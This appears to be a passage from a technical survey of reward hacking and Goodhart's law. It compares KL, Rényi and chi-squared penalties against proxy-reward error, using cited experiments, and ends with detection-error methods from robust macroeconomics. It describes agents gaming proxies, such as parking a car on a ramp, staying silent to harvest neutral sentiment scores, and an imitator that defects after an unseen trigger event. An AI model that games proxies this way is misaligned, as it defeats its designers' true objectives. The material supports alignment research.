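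Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, which meet its two further conditions because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and the score depends only on the finished text. If the true objective is light-tailed and the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy scores whose true value is no better than the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

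The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence will more likely grow together under a fixed penalty, which could still produce real improvement. They are more worried about a cap on KL. In their toy model, an agent can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the proxy's errors and how severe those errors are. Once the proxy score is high, the agent gains most by making the errors more severe, and it stays under the cap by lowering the quality of its answers.

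A quantilizer's guarantee still holds under heavy tails, because the bound k/q needs only a finite average error, but the quantilizer may do no better than π₀. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that chooses at random among actions scoring above a threshold, which is a quantilizer. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's average true value falls back to that of π₀ as the threshold rises, because a very high score almost always comes from one huge error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the tail of the error determines whether optimizing a measure ends up useless (what they call the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the strong form).

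### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, the KL-penalized policy's true value grows without limit as β falls to zero. In the bell-curve example with σ = 0.5, an error independent of the true value accounts for a quarter of the proxy's gain, compared with half in the worst case.

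Independence is the doubtful assumption, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. In their counterexample, the true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero unless the true value lies between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is right on average at every true value, and all the tails are light. But actions with very high scores almost all come from the noisy group, where the true value can't exceed 1. As the score rises, their average true value approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because within the noisy group a higher true value makes a very high score much more likely. The spread formula predicts this failure because the proxy and the error have the same standard deviation far out in the tail, so s − σ is zero.

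A heavier tail in the proxy's error isn't always worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a family of heavy-tailed errors that depend on the true goal, and within that family a lighter tail drives the goal to zero faster.

The same pattern shows up in reward models. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, using several reward models. The problems were in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both groups follow bell curves, the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one at about

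n = exp((gap in means)² / (2·(gap in standard deviations)²))

If correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation 0.4 higher, best-of-n starts getting worse after about 23 answers, or 2.2 nats of KL divergence. If the standard deviation is only 0.25 higher, this happens after about 3,000 answers, or 7 nats. With enough answers, best-of-n almost always picks a wrong one, even though both score distributions have light tails.

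This calculation determines how far to optimize, but it requires knowing which answers are wrong. Yano and colleagues avoid that requirement by fitting two bell curves to the scores alone, treating the lower one as the wrong answers, and stopping when the curves predict that more sampling will hurt. With the reward model that misled best-of-n most often, the method beat ordinary best-of-n in cases where more sampling hurt, and it used fewer answers. It fails if wrong answers score higher on average than correct ones, because the fit then swaps the two groups.

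### Measuring the tails of reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and compared the scores with normal and exponential curves. They also estimated how heavy the tails were with the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample. Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's on random strings. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

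Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about two points above an ordinary answer, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points. They concluded that the rewards are light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

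Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) plots 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. It finds that the body of the distribution is often skewed, but the upper tail is close to a truncated bell curve. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

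*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) found that estimates of the tail index can depend heavily on the number of prompts and the scale of the scores. The index is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential-like tails and negative for tails with a hard end. The scores came from a toxicity classifier, not a reward model. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The classifier's scores, which run from 0 to 1, gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, apparently very heavy tails. After a transformation that removes the upper and lower limits, the indices were between −0.18 and 0.

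By the formula Zhou uses, the top 5% of 16,000 texts would give the index to within about 0.07, so a sample of that size can't distinguish an index of zero from a slightly positive one. Even an index of exactly zero wouldn't prove that a KL penalty is safe, because lognormal tails and tails that fall like exp(−√x) both have an index of zero but are heavy by Kwa and colleagues' definition. The theorem depends on how the tail behaves at arbitrarily high scores, and a sample covers only part of that range.

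Training can find outputs that a clean sample from π₀ misses. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to feed raw tokens, often nonsense, directly to a reward model. With a KL penalty, the trained model's scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and past some point a second reward model rated the outputs lower as the first rated them higher. The theorem concerns the base model's scores, so this experiment doesn't show that the base distribution has heavy tails.

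### Clipping the reward, or changing the divergence

The simplest way to handle heavy tails is to bound the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that this prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and that researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1. But clipping can introduce errors. If designers clip a stock-trading agent's profits, its reward won't reflect the full size of very large gains or losses.

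Designers who limit the reward have to limit it for each answer separately. If they instead pass the average reward through a function with a ceiling and then subtract the KL penalty, an agent with heavy-tailed rewards can get close to the ceiling with almost no divergence. It then has little to gain from real improvement, so its true value stays near the base model's.

Even then, limiting the proxy doesn't limit the error, because the true value of an action can still be extremely low. If the true value also lies between −1 and 1, the error can't exceed 2, and Mroueh's bound for bounded quantities gives a worst-case average error of 2√(2·KL). At half a nat this reaches 2, the largest error possible, so the bound is no longer useful. Mroueh considers bounded rewards unrealistic, since most reward models end in a layer whose output has no limits.

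The alternative is to charge more for large probability ratios. Under a KL penalty, a policy can raise a rare action's probability a millionfold at little cost if it still takes the action rarely. The Rényi divergence of order α averages a power of the ratio instead of its log:

D_α = ln E_π[(π/π₀)^(α−1)] / (α − 1)

As α falls to 1, D_α becomes KL divergence, and as α grows it approaches the log of the largest ratio, which a quantile rule caps. Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy under a cap on D_α. This policy rejects every action that scores below a cut-off t and weights the rest by (U − t)^(1/(α−1)). For large α the exponent is close to zero, so all accepted actions get nearly the same weight and the agent is almost a quantilizer. At α = 2 the weight rises linearly above the cut-off, which corresponds to the chi-squared penalty in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024).

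The assumption about the error weakens as α grows. Under a cap on D_α, Hölder's inequality limits the worst loss as long as the average of |e|^(α/(α−1)) is finite. For α = 2 this is the average squared error, and for very large α it is nearly the average of |e|, which is the k in the quantile rule.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues had to make the rewards heavy-tailed by raising a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10 while keeping their order. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores with β = 1, and used a stronger reward model to supply the gold reward, a stand-in for the true objective. The gold reward rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty as the policy moved away from the base model, whereas it rose and then levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. But they kept β fixed while changing the divergence, so a larger KL coefficient might have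 prevented some of the collapse.

### Nats per answer and nats per token

The KL divergence of a language model's whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat for an answer of 100 tokens and 10 nats for one of 1,000. With σ = 0.5, the worst average error for the whole answer is about 0.7 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. Similarly, a coefficient of 0.1 on the average divergence per token is a penalty of only 0.0001 per nat of a 1,000-token answer. A designer who calculates β from σ and the bound above therefore has to check that σ and the bound both refer to whole answers.

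In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why the total KL is the right quantity to limit. The language model Mixtral played a student, and an agent fine-tuned from the same model played the teacher. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded to a sentiment classifier. Cohen and colleagues couldn't find a fixed per-token penalty that worked, because the agent either never started learning or ignored the penalty after finding a high-reward strategy. They therefore gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation, which is about 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token.

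The agents, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing, because their silence made an empty reply from the student likely, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. They used most of their KL budget at the start to switch to silence, and each further silent turn used almost none. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. A language model judge preferred the base model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

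Cohen and colleagues then made the conversations longer while keeping the total KL budget the same, which lowers the divergence per token. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. Someone who tracked only the divergence per token would have concluded that the agents had become more cautious.

Their theorem describes an idealized case of the same behavior. The base model is a perfect Bayesian imitator of trusted people. It considers every computable hypothesis about them and gives shorter programs more weight. One hypothesis is that the people behave as recorded until some event that has never happened, and then pursue the proxy as hard as possible. No recorded data can rule this out, so the imitator gives it some probability, which depends only on the length of the extra program. If the extra program takes 30 bits, the agent can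 wait for the event and then pursue the proxy indefinitely with a total KL divergence of at most 21 nats. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe KL budget extremely slowly.

So a small divergence from the base model doesn't imply a small divergence from the people it imitates. If people never take an action but the imitator gives it a tiny probability, an agent that copies the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. Changing β can't correct this, because the error is in π₀. Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic base model instead, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible hypothesis and assigns the remaining probability to asking a person for help. With high probability, a cap on the divergence from this model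 is at least as strict as the same cap on the divergence from the trusted people. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such a model for a large language model.

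## Setting the penalty from the correlation between proxy and true reward

The KL bounds in the last section depend on how common very large errors are, which a sample can't establish. The approach in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) needs only a correlation. It assumes that the proxy and true objective have a correlation r above zero on the states and actions that π₀ visits, because designers choose a proxy that tracks what they want on behavior they have seen. In ordinary traffic, for instance, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. On states and actions that π₀ never visits, the proxy and true objective can differ by any amount.

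They define reward hacking as occurring when an agent optimized for such a proxy ends up with less true reward than π₀. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition.

### From the correlation to a bound

Let u be the proxy and v the true objective, each standardized so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 under π₀. A correlation of r means that

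v = r·u + √(1 − r²)·w

where the remainder w also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π₀ and is uncorrelated with u. An agent that moves away from π₀ gains r times its proxy gain, plus or minus whatever happens to w. Because w averages zero under π₀,

E_π[w] = E_π₀[(π/π₀ − 1)·w]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of an average product to the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of w is 1. The average square of the other factor is the chi-squared divergence,

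χ²(π‖π₀) = E_π₀[(π/π₀ − 1)²] = E_π[π/π₀] − 1

So the true gain, in standard deviations of the true objective, is at least

r·E_π[u] − √(1 − r²)·√χ²

Dividing the bound by r shows that the penalty should be √(1 − r²)/r standard deviations of proxy score per unit of √χ², which is 0.48 at r = 0.9 and 1.73 at r = 0.5. Like the Rényi cap of order 2 in the last section, this bound requires only a finite variance, not a light tail.

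In the running example, a policy that shifts the bell curve up by m has a KL divergence of m²/2 and a χ² of exp(m²) − 1. At r = 0.9 the bound is highest at a shift of one standard deviation (0.5 nats), where it guarantees a true gain of 0.33. For small shifts √χ² is about m, so the bound is roughly (r − √(1 − r²))·m. Below r = 0.71 the bound is negative, so the agent should stay at π₀.

That cut-off appears because the derivation is loose: the Cauchy–Schwarz step allows a w that is correlated with the proxy, which the definition of w rules out. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) solves for the exact worst case, which replaces √χ² with √(χ² − g²), where g is the proxy gain E_π[u]. Laidlaw and colleagues instead apply the inequality to u − r·v and get a true gain of at least (g − √(1 − r²)·√χ²)/r. The penalty coefficient on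 √χ² is then √(1 − r²), or 0.44 at r = 0.9 and 0.87 at r = 0.5. Under both bounds, some shift is worthwhile at any r above zero.

| Bound | Best shift, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed gain | Best shift, r = 0.5 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Cauchy–Schwarz | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Liu and colleagues (exact) | 1.01 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

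A KL penalty produces a plain shift, which is not the best reply to this adversary. The best reply has the form that Zhang and colleagues derived for the Rényi cap, with weights that rise linearly above a cut-off. At r = 0.9, it discards the bottom 60% and guarantees a gain of 0.81. At r = 0.5, it discards only the bottom 9% and guarantees a gain of 0.23.

The two policies from the first section, the 10% quantilizer and the KL-penalized policy with β = 0.466, both have a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from π₀. At r = 0.9, the exact bound guarantees the quantilizer a gain of at least 0.52 but allows the KL-penalized policy a loss of up to 2.3. The quantilizer's χ² divergence is 9 and the KL-penalized policy's is 99, because the KL-penalized policy greatly raises the probability of a few very rare actions.

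### Comparing states visited, not action probabilities

For an agent that makes many choices in a row, the derivation works only if π and π₀ stand for occupancy, which is how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Kosoy's extension of the quantilizer compared similar visit frequencies. Most KL penalties instead compare action probabilities at each step, and small differences in those can add up over many steps.

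Laidlaw and colleagues give an example with a simulated diabetes patient. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than π₀ at each step has nearly the same action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that no penalty on the average action divergence per step can rule this out, whatever its coefficient. In their proof, π₀ has a small probability at each step of moving from one state to a second state, which it can never leave. The proxy prefers the second state and the true objective prefers the first. The agent doubles the probability of moving. If that probability rises from 1% to 2% and the discount factor is 0.99, the KL divergence in the first state is only 0.004 nats per step, yet the agent spends a third more of its discounted time in the second. Making the steps smaller and the horizon longer shrinks the average divergence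 toward zero but leaves the harm about the same size.

For a language model that answers a prompt, the KL summed over the tokens equals the occupancy KL, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ once designers train language-model agents over long conversations or with tools.

Occupancy is harder to compute than action probabilities, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of π₀. They use its output as an estimate of the log of the occupancy ratio. To keep training stable, they clip the resulting penalty and drop the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². Both steps weaken the penalty where the ratio is largest, which is where the penalty matters most for the bound.

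### How the penalty did in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments, each with a proxy that an unrestrained agent exploits.

- **Traffic:** Self-driving cars merge onto a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. The unrestrained agent parks a car on the on-ramp so that highway traffic never slows. π₀ imitates a standard model of human driving.
- **Pandemic:** The agent sets lockdown levels in a simulated epidemic, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. π₀ imitates a mix of hand-written and real government strategies.
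- **Glucose:** The agent doses insulin. The true objective is the patient's health risk, and the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin. π₀ imitates a conventional controller.
- **Language model:** The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion supplies the gold reward. π₀ is a 1.4-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning on the reward.
- **Tomatoes:** A robot waters plants in a small grid, and standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered. π₀ is a good policy that acts at random 10% of the time.

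The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | π₀ | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
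| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.62 | 9.17 |

(For KL on occupancy in the tomato grid, the paper's summary gives 7.07, but its full results include a coefficient that reached 7.62.)

Most of the improvement comes from comparing occupancy. A KL penalty on actions barely improved on π₀ in the pandemic and did slightly worse in glucose, while a KL penalty on occupancy did well in both and beat χ² in the pandemic. The clearest advantage for χ² itself is in the language model, where it was easier to tune. It beat π₀ at every coefficient from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range, while the KL penalty did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. At its best coefficient, one of the five KL runs still collapsed, and a language model judge preferred its answers to those of π₀ only 12% of the time. (This experiment penalized χ² and not its square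 root, so the formula for the weight doesn't apply to it.)

Laidlaw and colleagues tried weights from 1 down to 0.01 standard deviations of the proxy and kept the one with the highest true reward, rather than computing a weight from a measured r. A designer could not choose a weight this way. In all four environments with an occupancy penalty, the best χ² weight was 0.2. By their formula, this corresponds to r = 0.98, a proxy that accounts for 96% of the variance in the true objective. In traffic, at least one run went badly wrong at a weight of 0.1, and the typical run did at 0.05. Those weights correspond to r = 0.995 and r = 0.999, so near r = 1 a tiny overestimate of the correlation can remove most of the protection.

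Liu and colleagues trained agents against their exact worst case in the same environments. They gave the discriminator much more training because they found that the original agents still visited states that π₀ never reached. They also reported results for each r from 0.1 to 0.9 in four environments. The agent beat π₀ for r between 0.2 and 0.6 in the tomato grid, at 0.3 and 0.4 in traffic, and at 0.7 or more in the pandemic and glucose simulations. At other values of r it did worse than π₀, and in the tomato grid it earned almost nothing at those values.

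In theory a low r should be safe, because it makes the penalty so heavy that the agent stays at π₀. The agents trained with r = 0.1 did not stay there, presumably because the estimated penalty is noisy and a heavy weight amplifies the noise. The worst-case returns also fell short of the theory. Copying π₀ guarantees a standardized return of zero, but in these four environments every agent that Liu and colleagues trained had a negative worst case at the r used to train it, so even the agents that beat π₀ had no guarantee of doing at least as well as π₀.

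### An angle instead of a correlation

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) treat each reward function as a vector with one entry per state and action, remove the part that no policy can affect, and measure the angle between the proxy and the true objective. If the designers know that this angle is at most θ, the policy with the best worst case maximizes the proxy minus a penalty on movement at right angles to it, with a weight proportional to tan θ. If r = cos θ, then tan θ is √(1 − r²)/r, the same weight as before. An angle of about 26° gives 0.48 and an angle of 60° gives 1.73. Liu and colleagues' exact penalty has the same geometry, since χ² − g² measures the part of the agent's movement that doesn't raise the proxy. However, χ² gives more weight to movement toward actions that π₀ rarely takes, while Karwowski and colleagues use no base distribution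 and weight all states and actions equally.

They also derive a rule for when to stop training. As an agent optimizes a proxy, it reaches limits on what any policy can do and has to change direction, so each further step raises the proxy less. A step at angle φ to the proxy can lower some candidate true objective once θ + φ exceeds 90°. The agent should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate, which is 44% of that rate for θ = 26° and 87% for θ = 60°. These are the two weights in Laidlaw and colleagues' formula, because sin θ = √(1 − r²).

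Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables, with 30,400 combinations of settings. Optimizing the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of them. With the correct θ, early stopping prevented every such drop, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because the rule stops as soon as any objective within θ of the proxy could fall, even though most of them would still be rising. If the designers' θ is too small, the agent can do as badly as one trained without early stopping.

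### Chi-squared penalties for learned rewards

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* arrives at χ² by considering a reward learned from limited data, a fixed set of human comparisons between answers drawn from π₀. The learned reward is accurate on answers the data cover, and the coverage coefficient E_π[π/π₀], which equals 1 + χ², measures how much a policy π relies on answers the data don't cover. By the same inequality as before, the average error under π is at most the root-mean-square error under π₀ times the square root of this coefficient.

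For a bell curve shifted by one standard deviation the coefficient is 2.7, and for a shift of two it is 55. Doubling the shift therefore requires about 20 times as much data for the same accuracy, although the KL divergence is only four times as large. The paper applies this in χPO, a training method that changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO fine-tunes a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and χPO replaces its implicit KL penalty with a mixture of KL and χ². With enough comparisons, the resulting model does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, and never much worse than π₀.

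Laidlaw and colleagues prove that r is at least 1 − ε if a learned reward's mean squared error under π₀ is at most a fraction ε of the true objective's variance. This bound can be tightened to r ≥ √(1 − ε), because no score with correlation r can predict the true objective with a mean squared error below a fraction 1 − r² of its variance. Their weight √(1 − r²) is then at most √ε, so a reward model with 10% error (ε = 0.1) needs a weight of no more than 0.32.

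### Measuring r

All of these numbers require some access to the true objective. Liu and colleagues suggest having people label a sample of actions from π₀, computing the correlation, and using the lower end of its confidence interval. With 100 labels and a measured r of 0.9, a standard 95% interval has a lower end of 0.85, which raises the weight from 0.48 to 0.61. That increase is modest, but the interval assumes the data are roughly normally distributed.

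Suppose instead that the true objective equals the proxy in the running example, except that the one action in 10,000 that scores above 3.72 is worth 48 points less than its score. The correlation is then 0.9. Nine out of ten audits of 1,000 ordinary actions would contain no such action, so they would show a correlation of 1, for which the formula gives no penalty. An agent that knew the correlation was 0.9 and shifted by one standard deviation would gain about 0.85 points of true value. A shift of three standard deviations would lose about 8 points.

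Even a correct r may not yield a usable penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for every r between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves both proxy and true reward but their bound never rises above zero. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for the same problem in four small grid worlds. It compared a safe starting policy, a policy that exploits the proxy and a policy trained on the true reward, and tested whether any weight on √χ² would rank the one trained on the true reward highest. With one way of turning learned values into actions, such a weight existed in every run of one world and in no run of the other three. With another, it existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and none of the runs. If the exploiting policy scores higher on the proxy and lies closer to π₀ than the policy trained on the true reward, no penalty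 on distance can favor the latter. But the test covered only three policies per world, and a policy partway to the one trained on the true reward might still have scored best.

The correlation also tends to fall as the agent moves away from its starting policy. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, collected answers throughout the fine-tuning of a language model and paired each with the original model's answer to the same prompt. The reward model preferred the same answer as a stronger gold model 75.9% of the time when the answers used only wording supported by the reward model's training data, and 58.1% of the time otherwise. The share of unsupported answers grew during fine-tuning. If the scores were jointly normal, these agreement rates would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.73 and 0.25.

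The bound still holds despite this decline, because it assumes a correlation only under π₀ and allows for the worst case elsewhere. But it gets looser as χ² grows, and it fails on answers that π₀ never gives. Designers who can keep collecting labels could treat a partly trained policy as the new π₀ and measure r again there. In Dai and colleagues' case, a drop in r from 0.73 to 0.25 would raise the weight √(1 − r²)/r from 0.9 to 3.8.

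## Detection-error probabilities in robust macroeconomics

To measure k, σ or r, someone has to judge the true value of a sample of actions. Macroeconomists who suspect that their model of the economy is wrong can't observe the true model and have only a short record of past data. So they ask how far the truth could be from their model without being detectable in that record, and use that distance as the size of the ambiguity set. They measure detectability with the detection-error probability p, the average chance that a likelihood-ratio test on a record of a given length picks the wrong one of two models. If p is near 50%, the test does no better than chance. If p is near zero, the test would almost certainly have ruled out the alternative.

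### A household that doubts its model

The best-known application concerns the puzzle of why stocks return so much more than safe bonds. QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?* reports that in the postwar US, stocks returned 2.27% a quarter on average and safe bonds 0.32%. Over the same period, quarterly growth in household consumption had a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points. Households whose consumption varies so little should not need such a large reward for holding stocks unless they dislike risk intensely.

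Economists measure that dislike with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. Thomas Tallarini showed in 2000 that a model with γ of about 50 could match the returns. A household with γ = 50 would give up 8.7% of its wealth to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower that wealth by 10%, while one with γ = 1 would give up 0.5%. Robert Lucas objected that nobody has found values of 50 or 100 in people's choices of investments or insurance.

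Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, proposed that the household has ordinary risk aversion but doubts its model of consumption growth. In the simpler of their two models, the random walk, log consumption rises each quarter by

μ + σ·ε

where μ is 0.495%, σ is 0.5% and ε is an independent standard normal shock. The household plans against the adversary of the first section, who pays for each nat by which the shocks' probabilities depart from the household's model. The price, ξ there, is the robustness parameter θ here (not the angle in the last section), so a high θ describes a confident household. Writing c for log consumption and δ for the discount factor of 0.995 (β in the economists' notation), the household's value U satisfies

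U_t = c_t − δθ·ln E_t[exp(−U_{t+1}/θ)]

The same formula describes a household that trusts its model and has risk aversion γ = 1 + 1/((1 − δ)θ). The two households would make the same choices among all the consumption plans in this setting, so we can't tell them apart from data on those choices. Barillas and colleagues could therefore translate an implausible γ into a θ and ask whether that θ describes a reasonable amount of doubt about the model.

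To answer this, they needed the worst-case model. The adversary again tilts the probabilities toward bad outcomes, here by a factor proportional to exp(−U/θ). In the random-walk model a shock changes consumption permanently, so a shock of one standard deviation changes U by σ/(1 − δ), which happens to equal 1 with these numbers. The tilt therefore moves the mean of ε from 0 to

w = −σ/((1 − δ)θ)

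### From θ to p

Okubo (2018), in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, sets out the original procedure, which relies on simulation:

1. Choose θ and compute the worst-case model.
2. Simulate many histories of 235 quarters, the length of the US record from 1948 to 2006, from the household's own model. Count how often a likelihood-ratio test picks the worst-case model.
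3. Simulate as many histories from the worst-case model, and count how often the test picks the household's model.
4. Average the two error rates to get p.
5. Repeat with other values of θ to find the one that gives a plausible p.

This took 100,000 or 500,000 simulated histories per model for each value of θ. With normal shocks, a short derivation replaces them. Over T quarters, the log of the likelihood ratio between the worst-case model and the household's model is

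ln L = w·Σε − T·w²/2

If the household's model is right, the sum of the shocks has mean 0 and variance T, so ln L follows a normal distribution with mean −Tw²/2 and standard deviation |w|√T. The test errs when ln L is positive, which requires ln L to exceed its mean by at least |w|√T/2 standard deviations. If the worst-case model is right, the mean is +Tw²/2 and the spread is the same, so the test errs equally often. Therefore

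p = Φ(−|w|√T/2)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. For the random walk, the test amounts to checking whether average growth over the record was above or below the midpoint between the two models' averages. Okubo credits Edouard Djeutem with an earlier version of the formula and extends it to other consumption models in which the household's value is linear in normal shocks.

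Suppose a researcher chooses p = 0.10. Since Φ(−1.28) is 0.10, |w| is 2 × 1.28/√235, or 0.167. The matching θ is 5.98, and the equivalent risk aversion is 34. The household fears that consumption grows by 0.411% a quarter instead of 0.495%, or about 1.65% a year instead of 2%. The difference would be hard to notice in 59 years of data, but it would leave consumption 18% lower after 60 years. By QuantEcon's formulas, the household would give up about 8% of its consumption for a smooth path with the same average level, compared with 0.25% for a household that trusted the model.

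The formula also turns p into a radius in nats. A shift of w has a KL divergence of w²/2 per quarter, and substituting for |w| gives the divergence over the whole record:

T·w²/2 = 2·[Φ⁻¹(p)]²

A detection-error probability of p = 0.10 corresponds to a total KL divergence of 3.3 nats, regardless of the length of the record. This conversion assumes only that the log likelihood ratio is normally distributed. A similar test can compare two candidate reward models on a set of human comparisons.

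### Why θ doesn't carry over

Barillas and colleagues also studied a trend-stationary model, in which consumption returns to a steady trend and closes 2% of any gap each quarter. Because shocks fade, a shock of one standard deviation changes the household's value by only σ/(1 − ρδ), or 0.20, where ρ is 0.98. (According to QuantEcon's commentary, the effect is larger in this model, but its own formula and results show a smaller one.) With θ still at 5.98, the worst-case shift is 0.034 and p is 40%. The same θ therefore makes the household fear an alternative that a test would detect about 90% of the time in the first model, but only 60% of the time in this one.

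Like β, θ is a penalty per nat, so its effect depends on how much each shock affects utility. Keeping the detection-error probability p at 10% in the trend-stationary model requires lowering θ to 1.2.

| p | Shift \|w\| | KL over the record | θ, random walk | θ, trend-stationary | γ, random walk | γ, trend-stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.110 | 1.4 nats | 9.1 | 1.8 | 23 | 110 |
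| 0.10 | 0.167 | 3.3 nats | 6.0 | 1.2 | 34 | 168 |
| 0.05 | 0.215 | 5.4 nats | 4.7 | 0.94 | 44 | 215 |
| 0.03 | 0.245 | 7.1 nats | 4.1 | 0.82 | 50 | 245 |
| 0.01 | 0.304 | 10.8 nats | 3.3 | 0.66 | 62 | 303 |

At a given p, both models have the same shift and the same KL divergence. They also have the same discounted KL divergence, which an economist would cap in the constraint form of the problem. It is 2.8 nats for p = 0.10. Doubt has the same effect on asset prices in both models because that effect depends only on the shift. It adds about |w| to the highest ratio of extra return to risk that investors can demand. The stock market's ratio is 0.25 a quarter, and both models reach it when p is about 0.03. Barillas and colleagues accordingly report nearly identical asset prices for the two models at a fixed detection-error probability.

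The published risk-aversion figures for the trend-stationary model differ. According to Okubo, the 2009 paper gave about 75 as the value that matches stock returns, while Hansen and Sargent's 2008 book *Robustness* gave about 250. Okubo could not reproduce the 75 and used 250. QuantEcon repeats the 75, but its formulas support the higher figure. At γ = 75 the ratio of extra return to risk is 0.08, less than a third of the value needed to match the data, and it reaches 0.25 at a γ of about 245. The 168 in QuantEcon's table is the risk aversion at p = 0.10, where the model still produces only about two-thirds of the needed ratio.

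The detection-error probability p can itself be uncertain, because it depends on estimated parameters. For the random walk with γ = 50, Okubo's p is 0.030 with a standard error of 0.005. For the trend-stationary model with γ = 250, it is 0.028 with a standard error of 0.049, mostly because the data provide little information about ρ, which determines how quickly consumption returns to trend. If ρ is 0.97 instead of 0.98, p rises to about 0.09, and if ρ is 0.99, p falls below 0.001. Both of these values of ρ are within one standard error of the estimate.

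### Where the method came from

*A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk, and Model Detection* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) gives the general theory. Most macroeconomic models of the time assumed "rational expectations", meaning that the people in the model knew the true probabilities. A common defence was that people would eventually notice any mistake. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that this defence assumes an infinite history, while the economists estimating the models have only a finite one, and their tests leave them in doubt. The paper therefore gives the people in the model the same finite history and the same doubts as the economists.

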